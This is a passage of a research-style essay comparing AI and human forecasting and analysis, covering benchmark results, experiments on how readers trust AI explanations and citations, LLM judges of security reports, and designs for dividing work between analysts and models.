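To score the financial forecasts, Haque and colleagues divided the gap between the forecast and the actual figure by the average of the two. Suppose a report forecasts revenue of $90 billion and the company takes in $100 billion. The gap is $10 billion and the average is $95 billion, so the error is 10 ÷ 95 = 10.5%. They then averaged the errors across companies.

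| Forecast | Firm A's error | AI systems' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.6% | 18.7% to 24.7% |
| Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation | 6.6% | 10.8% to 38.6% |
| Operating income | 5.3% | 16.8% to 29.9% |
| Net income | 7.4% | 14.3% to 21.6% |
| Free cash flow | 51.9% | 9.5% to 18.5% |
| Earnings per share | 27.6% | 27.2% to 39.1% |

Firm A was clearly better on the first four lines. Its analysts built their forecasts up from individual products and quarters, while the AI systems forecast annual totals for the whole company. But Firm A was far worse than any AI system on free cash flow, and slightly worse than Gemini and Grok on earnings per share.

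Earnings per share are net income divided by the number of shares, so Firm A's errors of 7% on one and 28% on the other are odd. A few extreme cases or a difference in definitions could explain the gap. Haque and colleagues give Firm A the lowest error overall, 17.1% compared with 17.5% for Grok, but a simple average of the six lines gives Grok 17.1% and Firm A 18.3%. Firm B's error on earnings per share was 3.7%, compared with 10.3% or more for the AI systems, but three of those systems had lower errors than Firm B on revenue.

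The AI systems got their best result on share prices. Haque and colleagues counted a report as a "buy" if it valued the shares at least 10% above the market price and a "sell" if it valued them at least 10% below, and left out the rest. After six months, Firm A had been right about the direction 53.3% of the time and the AI systems 61.8% to 76.9% of the time. But Firm B was right 83.3% of the time, while the AI reports written to its outline were right 61.5% to 75.0% of the time.

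One firm did worse than all four systems and the other did better, but chance could easily produce this split with so few calls. Firm A's 53.3% may mean as few as 8 correct calls out of 15. The calls also weren't independent, because shares tend to rise and fall together. The AI figures are uncertain too, because Haque and colleagues give OpenAI's six-month result on Firm A's outline as 76.9% in the main comparison and 66.7% in an appendix.

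A rising market also makes "buy" recommendations look better than they are. A second measure corrects for this by subtracting the return on the S&P 500, and it also penalises wrong calls by the size of the miss. In the main comparison, three of the four AI systems still beat Firm A over six months, but none did over three months.

Reports with higher quality grades did not make more accurate predictions. GPT-4o with an ordinary web search got the direction right 84.2% of the time, more often than either firm, although its reports had an average quality grade of only 1.50. That accuracy could be 16 correct calls out of 19. Random guessing would do that well only about twice in a thousand attempts, but a model could also do it if nearly all its recommendations were "buy" in a rising market.

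### Could the systems have looked up the answers?

The professionals wrote their reports before the results came out. The AI systems wrote theirs later, in some cases after the company had published its earnings. The prompt instructed them to ignore anything newer than the professional report, but nothing enforced this. Haque and colleagues found that nearly all the sources cited in the AI reports met the cutoff, but a system could have read a later page without citing it.

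Leakage of this kind would help the AI systems, so it can't explain why Firm A forecast profits better. It could explain some of the AI systems' success with share prices. Widespread leakage seems unlikely, though, because systems with access to the results would probably not have missed revenue by 19% to 25%.

In any test that uses past events, a model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search may return an old page that someone has since updated. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has caught up with human forecasters, describes a system called AIA Forecaster. On two sets of questions that events had already settled, it had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the human group (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and a single leaked page can reveal the answer to a question. If a system read 30 results per question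 and the leaks were scattered at random, about 39% of questions would have at least one, though real leaks probably cluster on fewer questions.

The developers also tested their system on 64 questions whose answers nobody yet knew. They said this was too few to show whether the system was more or less accurate than the market's forecasts. The review therefore doesn't accept the earlier result as proof of parity. The best evidence comes from contests limited to questions about future events, because neither training nor search can reveal the outcomes.

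### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events.

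In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. They did so slightly early. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

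AI caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, before it did so on market questions. Dataset questions suit a system that can look up a lot of data and work out how often something has happened before. ForecastBench now scores forecasts from 0 to 100%, and Epoch AI explains that an uninformed guess earns 50%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that in April the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3% to 75.8%. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them.

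Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in defending them, but its objection to the July result is strong. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the AI systems keep improving while the human predictions are not updated. The two groups have also mostly answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each group's questions were. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

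Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that, on market questions, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the current market price. That price is already a good forecast, so a program that copied it would do well without analysing anything. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse than the price. None had demonstrably beaten it. With 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 forecasters would appear to beat the price by luck alone, so Dominus applied a stricter threshold. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast.

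This objection applies equally to people and machines. It makes the claim that they perform equally well less impressive but doesn't refute it. If both start from the same good forecast and add little to it, their scores will be close whatever the quality of their research.

### Metaculus and its professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions at the same time, so the human score isn't out of date. One team is made up of ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their accuracy. The other is made up of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so no bot is chosen because it got lucky on the shared questions. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots and combines each team's answers, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

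The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the Pros gave 60% to the outcome and the bots gave 49%, the score is 100 × ln(0.49 ÷ 0.60) ≈ −20.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
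|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest score, −0.26. That is like giving 59.8% to an outcome that the Pros gave 60%. A gap at least that large would turn up about 94% of the time even if the teams were equally good, so the result gives no reason to think the Pros were better.

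The best individuals were still human. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Combining bots helped only up to a point, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The contests were small, with 99 questions shared by both teams in spring. Metaculus estimated that the bots' true score was between −4.87 and 2.37, so either side could be modestly ahead. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won theirs by larger margins, so a handful of questions could have changed the result. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the others, but only 21 questions were numerical.

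The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to anyone, in which bots compete against the site's regular users. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people came first and second in the spring of 2026, over about fifty questions, and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest on 20 August, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster, works with Preseen, the company behind the AI that came third in spring, but still regards these as exhibition results. With many entrants and few questions, the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled.

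By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions. The evidence supports "equal" more strongly than "beat". Most of the leading systems are specialised products that combine several models with their own search tools, and Alexander puts general products such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

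No one took part in these contests as an intelligence or financial analyst working on their own subject. The organisers chose the participants for their accuracy, and most analysts would probably do worse on the same questions. Friedman's NATO survey, which found officials overconfident, supports this, although those officials had no time for research. An analyst with secret sources or years of experience in one country might do better than the Pros on that country, but these contests don't test that.

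### What does a correct forecast say about the reasoning?

Suppose a report gives a 70% chance that Norland will close its border before June, because its fuel depots are full. Norland does close the border in May, but because of a disease outbreak in the neighbouring country. The fuel was for spring planting. The forecast scores well even though its explanation was wrong. A customer who concluded that full depots mean a closure would be misled the next time Norland filled them.

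The bots stayed level with the Pros over 99 varied questions, and a record that long is less likely to be luck. Good writing can't explain it either, because the writing doesn't affect the score. The bots must therefore be using real information, which is strong evidence that models produce more than the form of analysis. De Neufville describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. This is ordinary evidence-gathering, but few people would have had time to do it for a single question.

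But the record is evidence about the probabilities, not the explanations that come with them. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly and tells them to describe one scenario in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. The written answer will therefore always appear to consider an alternative, even if the bot takes its probability from past frequencies or a betting market. That may be a very good way to forecast, but the explanation would not be the reason for the probability.

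Contest questions also leave out part of an analyst's job, because someone else has already chosen the question, defined the terms and set a deadline, usually within months. De Neufville argues that a probability alone is of limited use to decision-makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so.

Conditional forecasts, such as how likely a border closure would be if Norland cancelled its rail contract, come closer to testing that. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year ago and found that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at this, but couldn't say by how much.

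Even a good conditional forecast may not identify a cause. Norland might cancel the contract because it had already decided to close the border. The cancellation would then predict the closure without causing it. Events can't settle the causal question, because nobody can replay the same spring with the contract in place. The institute's solution is Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what difference the change made. Skill at the game may not carry over to real politics, but the game would at least test whether models can tell a cause from a warning sign.

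Good average scores can also hide a weakness in one subject. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. One miss proves little, but Alexander writes that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Comparing people's scores with models' scores won't reveal a mistake they share, because it lowers both scores equally.

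## Can readers tell shallow analysis from rigorous analysis?

Customers usually have to decide how much to trust an analysis before events show whether it was right. In experiments, readers often accept well-presented mistakes, but they do better when they have real sources to consult or a reward for being right.

### Explanations and citations

The cleanest experiments change how an answer looks without changing its accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults used an AI system to help answer factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether it came with a one-paragraph explanation and whether it listed three sources.

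| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Justification rating when right (1–7) | Justification rating when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

When answers came without an explanation, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Adding an explanation raised the ratings by almost three points whether the answer was right or wrong, and the explained right and wrong answers ended up level. People noticed that an answer had reasons but couldn't tell whether the reasons were good. The explained answers were much longer than the one-sentence versions, so some of the effect may be due to length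 alone.

Including sources with the AI's answers made people less likely to accept wrong ones. The source pages were real, relevant and generally accurate, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when a source contradicted it. But participants clicked on a source for only 22 to 28% of the answers that included sources.

People also did better on the three of the twelve wrong explanations that contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. Readers will have fewer such clues as models contradict themselves less often.

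Citing sources can also make readers trust an AI answer more, even when the links are invalid. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules to 4,927 US adults. Reference links increased trust by the same amount whether or not they were valid, and had more effect on people with less education.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that citations raised trust only slightly. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer out of 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, a rise of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Unlike Li and Aral, they found that random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. After adjusting for differences between participants, relevant citations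 added 0.39 points compared with none, and random ones about 0.13. Participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over a citation to see the web address.

Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed how certain the AI was of each part of its answer. The highlighting reduced trust even when it signalled high certainty. This is discouraging for analysts, because the tradecraft standards require them to state their uncertainty. A reader might prefer the flat claim that Norland "plans to close its border" to the careful version, which states low confidence and gives a rival explanation. But coloured highlighting differs from an analyst's wording, and readers used to intelligence reports may react differently.

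The evidence on whether explanations make readers overconfident is mixed. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Their confidence was 3.21 out of 5 without the model's explanations and 4.38 with them, but their accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 63.4%. However, in a larger experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), confidence averaged 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.70 or 5.78 with one, depending on the type.

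### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer without scrutinising it. Shaw thinks people do this partly because AI "carries few markers of doubt" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident rationale.

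| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available but wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time, but many of them would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions it got wrong. If it affected only those answers, consulting it lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

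Although this chatbot was designed to be wrong about half the time, people who had it got about 51% of the questions right, more than those without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. More worryingly, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, so they had little sense of when it was wrong.

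In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them immediately whether they were right. This raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, and their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong from 30.7% to 45.5%. But people with the same rewards and feedback got 64.2% right when they answered without the chatbot, so wrong advice still lowered accuracy substantially.

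The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. This matters for analysis because an employer can reward careful reading but can rarely tell a reader straight away whether a report is right. The puzzles are also easier to check than reports. A professional reader has more at stake than 20 cents, but checking why Norland is storing diesel takes much more work than checking the price of the ball with simple arithmetic.

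### What the workslop survey shows

Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "workslop" in the Harvard Business Review article *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward, leaving the recipient to interpret, correct or redo it. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients estimated that each instance took almost two hours to deal with.

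A survey like this can show that many employees think they receive such work and resent it. About half of those surveyed thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability afterwards. But the respondents decide what counts as workslop, and they may blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing, so the survey can't measure how much workslop there is. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people generally can't reliably beat chance at telling AI-generated content from human work, and that they do worse with text than with images or voices.

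The survey also misses weak AI work that was polished enough to fool its readers, which matters most to the charge against AI analysis. Recipients can report only the workslop they notice, so the 40% is evidence that readers often see through AI work, but it doesn't measure how often they are fooled.

In *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (2026), Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock report that 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. This figure is probably more reliable than complaints about others' work, because people seldom exaggerate their own faults. But it leaves out poor work that the senders thought was good.

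The best-known figure from the survey, a cost of over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people, is much weaker. It is based on $186 a month for each of the 41% of employees affected, an amount calculated from respondents' estimates of their lost time and their stated salaries. The calculation doesn't subtract the time AI saved or the time people would have lost to bad human work. BetterUp, which ran the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab, sells a platform that it presents as a solution. Another of its pages gives the sample as 1,004 people instead of 1,150.

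In a later survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) made a similar complaint, that AI moves work to the reader instead of eliminating it. One objected to polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Another was just as annoyed when senders openly asked the reader to verify an AI draft, because they were still passing on the work.

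### Can an LLM judge do better?

LLM judges don't get tired or skip pages, but they tend to favour longer answers and text from their own model, and the order in which they see two answers can change the verdict. Researchers can correct for order by running each comparison in both orders. Correcting for length is harder, because a longer report may contain more substance.

Judges also tend to agree with people more about presentation than about substance. Both can see whether a report has clear headings, but the quality of its evidence depends on things outside the text. That may be why they agreed least about evidence in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. A judge that agrees with human graders is also only as reliable as they are. If the graders reward polish, a judge that matches them perfectly will too, much as training on human approval can reward persuasive errors.

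The best evidence on judging professional analysis comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Their analysts write a report on each serious alert, explaining what happened and whether it matters. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) drew criteria for judging these reports from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners.

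The practitioners cared more about content than form. The resulting 11 criteria include a clear conclusion, prioritised next steps, knowledge of what each device is for, and a link between evidence and conclusion that an outsider could check. They resemble those in Directive 203 but give more weight to what the reader should do next.

Okada and colleagues turned the criteria into a checklist and compared two ways of using it. A plain judge received the report and the checklist items. A guided judge first turned each item into questions about that report. If a report attributed unusual traffic to maintenance, for example, one question would be whether the timing of the traffic matched the maintenance notice. The guided judge then reconsidered its scores in light of the plain judge's.

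When both judges ran on GPT-4.1, their scores had almost the same correlation with experts' scores, 0.63 for the plain judge and 0.64 for the guided one. But the plain judge's typical error was 1.27 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.88 for the guided judge. Correlation doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only whether scores rise and fall together. If experts give four reports 1, 2, 3 and 4, a judge that gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlates perfectly with the experts but scores every report one point too high. Okada and colleagues found that the plain judge tended to score too high.

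They also planted defects in good reports. One set of rules removed the assumptions and reasoning behind the conclusion but kept the conclusion itself and the confident tone, which is almost exactly what critics mean by shallow analysis. The researchers then checked whether each judge's comments identified the defect.

| Judge | Clearly identified | Partly identified | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16 | 15 | 13 |
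| Guided | 29 | 9 | 6 |

In one case, a report described the devices involved and their known vulnerabilities and concluded that the alert was harmless, but never explained what triggered it. The plain judge accepted the report because it covered the expected topics, while the guided judge marked it down. The judge therefore needed both a good checklist and instructions on what counts as meeting each item.

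The guided judge may have had an advantage, because the researchers based its instructions and the planted defects on the same criteria. They also decided themselves whether a comment had identified a defect. No human reviewers searched the reports for the same defects, so the results don't show whether an experienced reviewer would have found more.

A smaller test suggests that LLM judges have trouble recognising generic writing. Three practitioners gave the plain judge's comments an average of 2.67 out of 5 for being specific and concrete, while an LLM gave them 4.03. Their ratings of the guided judge's comments were much closer, at 4.67 from the practitioners and 4.51 from the LLM. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, and the LLM rated more reports than they did, but the gap for the plain judge's comments is large.

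### The trap for novices

The people who gain most from an AI report often know the least about its subject and are the least able to check it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared how people judged an AI's answers based on how well they said they knew each problem. Those who knew the answer did best when they saw the AI's answer without an explanation, since they could check it against what they knew. Even people who said they knew the answer immediately had a false-trust rate of 28.6% with one type of explanation.

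General ability also helps. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about Norland and gets 15 wrong. Working alone, a newcomer would get 60 wrong and a veteran 20. The newcomer catches 2 of the model's 15 errors and the veteran catches 10, and neither rejects a correct answer. That leaves the newcomer with 13 errors instead of 60, and the veteran with 5 instead of 20. The newcomer gains far more from the model but also passes on more than twice as many of its errors, without knowing which answers are wrong.

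Telling this newcomer not to use the model would be bad advice. The danger is that others will treat the newcomer's approval as a check. A manager who reads that "a member of staff reviewed the report" may assume that the review removed most of the errors, when it removed only 2 of 15.

### Human polish and the cost of checking

Defenders of AI analysis can reply that none of this is new. People who hire human analysts are usually novices too, which is why they hire them. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* points out that long before AI, applicants who could pay for professional editing benefited from evaluators' taste for refined prose. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) makes the same point about badly constructed memos and slides. Some practitioners Okada and colleagues interviewed complained that security reports often just list the addresses of the machines involved,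 so the reader has to investigate again.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that polished writing used to take time, so it showed that the author had at least thought about the presentation, but now a hastily conceived study can read as confidently as a serious one. The paper doesn't measure this change, though the argument is plausible. Readers who used polish as a rough guide to effort can now rely on it less, although it was never good evidence of rigour.

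The better reply is that AI work is quick and inexpensive to check. The guided security judge took 196 seconds and cost about 4 cents per report, whereas a manager's feedback took more than 30 minutes on average. Software can also check a report's citations claim by claim, as in the audits of deep research systems. Few customers could afford to pay a person to do that for every report they read.

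The two kinds of check find different problems. The security judge read only the report, not the network records behind it, so it could detect missing reasons but not false ones. A citation checker can catch unsupported claims but not omissions. Neither check helps unless someone runs it, and most participants in these experiments left most of the sources unopened, even when they only had to click.

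An organisation can avoid this problem by running the checks before a report reaches its reader. Checking 10,000 reports would cost about $420, or roughly 4 cents each. People would still have to investigate whatever the software flagged, and it would miss some problems, since even the guided judge missed 6 of the 44 planted defects.

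## How do hybrid workflows divide the work, and on what argument?

In a hybrid workflow, people and models do different parts of one analysis. For example, software might check a report and people investigate what it flags. Designers of these workflows disagree about whether the person should work after the model, before it, or only when the model is likely to be wrong.

### The model gathers and drafts, the person judges

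In the most familiar design, an analyst sets the question, such as whether Norland will close its border before the end of May. The model searches, translates foreign reports, sorts the results and drafts a summary with sources. The analyst then opens the important sources, decides how far to trust each one, settles on a probability and takes responsibility for the report.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this arrangement a "sandwich" in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people check the result. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would belong in the middle. Defense One reported that they would help with drafts, sort incoming material, and flag trends for analysts to review.

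The usual argument is that analysts have too much to read. *The Analytic Edge*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS when AI tools were much weaker, argued that machines could sift the material and give analysts more "strategic bandwidth". This is a good reason to have a model do the reading, but it doesn't explain why a person should still make the judgements.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners who are building such a system, offers a reason for dividing the work. In their design, analysts set the questions, examine the quality and biases of sources, and decide how much weight each kind of event should have, while models take in new data and update the estimates continuously. For example, an analyst might decide how far a contract for rail deliveries should lower the probability that Norland closes its border. If Norland cancels the contract,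 the model updates the estimate at once. The system also keeps each analyst's original judgements, so a wrong forecast can be traced to a particular weight.

The practitioners keep these judgements human because a model's stated reasoning may not be what led to its conclusion. Their design partly avoids this weakness. If the recorded weights produce the estimate, anyone can inspect those weights, whether a person or a model chose them. The practitioners also write that accuracy becomes measurable "for the first time in history", although researchers had already scored more than a thousand Canadian intelligence forecasts. They acknowledge that their approach lacks a long track record.

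Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, gives other reasons for not delegating judgement. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that models often lack the data that matter and learn only from past events, and that the future isn't fixed. Governments also react to each other's moves, which makes politics harder to predict than the weather. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before.

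But people made that mistake, so the example shows that judgement is difficult when evidence is missing, not that people are better at it than models. Brenner's argument is stronger as a case against trusting any single forecaster.

### The person drafts, the model challenges

Reversing the order keeps the model from influencing the analyst's first judgement. The analyst studies the evidence and writes down a judgement with a probability before consulting the model. The model then checks each claim against its source, searches for contrary evidence and suggests other explanations. The analyst accepts or rejects each challenge, gives a reason, and revises the draft. For Norland, the model might flag that the cited photographs show only five of the six depots, or suggest that Norland expects a price rise.

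This design relies on the model to look for evidence that the analyst would rather not find. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that testing rival hypotheses used to take much time and labour, but AI tools can now do it at scale. The article calls for common standards across the intelligence agencies, including a record of the data, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. CSIS similarly hoped that machines would find reports that analysts had missed or discounted because they trusted a small set of sources.

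Testing more hypotheses won't necessarily improve the analysis. A model might follow the analysis of competing hypotheses more consistently than the British analysts in the tribe experiment did, but a table of fifty hypotheses gives no more guidance on how to weigh the evidence than a table of two.

A model can also invent weaknesses, as the lawyer Yule Guttenbeil found, so the analyst has to recognise which challenges are sound. The researchers in the analogy experiment similarly recommend that people choose among the analogies that models propose.

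### Measured error rates decide who does what

Both of these designs are based on the assumption that people are better than models at some part of the work. A routing system tests that assumption and gives each task to the person or model that makes fewer errors on similar tasks.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for doing this and tried it on fact-checking, where the task is to classify statements as true or false. It works as follows:

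1. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers adjust these estimates so that, for example, 80% of the statements rated at 80% really are true.
2. Accepting the model's verdict on those statements would therefore be right 80% of the time.
3. The researchers measure how often people classify such statements correctly when they can see the model's estimate.
4. If people are right more than 80% of the time, these statements go to people. Otherwise the model decides.

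People did better than the model only when its estimate was between about 33% and 69%, so the best rule was to give people those uncertain cases and automate the rest.

This method needs many past cases with known answers, but no theory about what machines can never do. An agency could collect enough cases for translation or for counting fuel tanks in photographs, but not for border closures by Norland, which has closed its border only a few times. Routing by the model's confidence is also risky when someone is trying to deceive the model, because a convincing forgery could lead it to give a confident answer that no person sees.

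### When do two do better than one?

Complementarity means that a person and a model together outperform whichever of them does better alone. This requires that they make different errors and that whoever combines their answers can recognise which one to trust.

Suppose an analyst and a model each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about Norland. The analyst gets 80 right and the model 85. Their best possible combined score depends on how many questions both get wrong. If both get the same 3 questions wrong, the model makes 12 errors that the analyst doesn't, and the analyst makes 17 that the model doesn't.

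In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the first of these figures the opportunity and the second the risk. The best possible joint score is the model's own score plus the opportunity, here 85 + 12 = 97. The last three columns of the table show the joint score if whoever combines the answers picks the right one in 50%, 70% or 90% of disagreements.

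| Both wrong | Only the analyst right | Only the model right | Best possible | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20 | 100 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 17 | 97 | 82.5 | 88.3 | 94.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| 15 | 0 | 5 | 85 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 |

The second row shows the expected result if the errors are unrelated, since 20% of 15% is 3%. Choosing by coin toss always gives 82.5, which is worse than using the model alone. With 3 shared errors, the chooser has to be right in more than 59% (17 ÷ 29) of disagreements to beat the model. With 10 shared errors, this rises to 67%. If the analyst shares all of the model's errors, even a perfect chooser can only match the model.

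*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a simple version of the condition. It assumes that when the person and the model agree, their shared answer is final. If the model is more accurate overall, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling the model. If the person is more accurate overall, the pair does better than either alone if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when choosing the model's answer over their own.

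Knowing when to leave the model's answer alone is as important as spotting its mistakes. With 3 shared errors, an analyst who overrules the model in every disagreement corrects 12 errors and introduces 17, which lowers the score from 85 to 80. An analyst who overrules it only 10 times, and is right 7 times, raises the score to 89 (85 + 7 − 3).

The "best possible" column applies only to choosing between two finished answers. An analyst who reads the model's argument may realise that both answers were wrong and reach a third. Campagner and colleagues also prove a more general condition that allows for this and for the opposite case, in which the analyst and the model were both right but the analyst abandons their shared answer.

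### How different are their errors?

An analyst often doesn't know how reliable an AI is on a new subject. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) uses a mathematical model of forecasting to examine when adding the AI's forecasts to a person's is still guaranteed to help. If the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's, some way of combining the two always improves on the person alone. If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough and the person is unreliable enough.

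In their tests with GPT-5 and a smaller version, human and AI errors did go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench questions and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. The first figure probably exaggerates the problem, because two forecasters' errors on yes-or-no questions nearly always have the same sign. Any forecast below 100% is too low if the event happens, and any forecast above 0% is too high if it doesn't.

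Prompts that asked the AI to think differently made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the fact-checking method, told MIT's digital economy initiative (MIT IDE) that developers could make a more basic change by training AI to concentrate on information that the person isn't already using. The resulting model might be less accurate but more useful to the person working with it.

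### Rules for the people and the models

A proposal from inside the US intelligence community would change the rules around analysis, whichever side goes first. It has five recommendations:

- Analysts should state what AI contributed and which prompts they used.
- Agencies should protect dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques, so that human thinking stays at the centre.
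- Analysts should use several AI models along with human judgement, so that they don't all converge on the same conclusion.
- Agencies should train analysts to recognise AI's invented facts, bias and overconfidence.
- Agencies should keep audit logs, validate AI's contributions and review cases in which an AI-derived judgement led to a mistake.

The third recommendation aims to make the errors differ and the fourth to improve the choice between answers, and complementarity requires both. Using several models may help less than it seems to, because they can share errors too. The logs could be the most useful part if they record the analyst's answer, the model's answer and the final one, because an agency could then count how often its analysts were right to overrule the model. Disclosing prompts is less useful to a reader, who would still not know whether anyone had opened the sources.

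### Objections and replies

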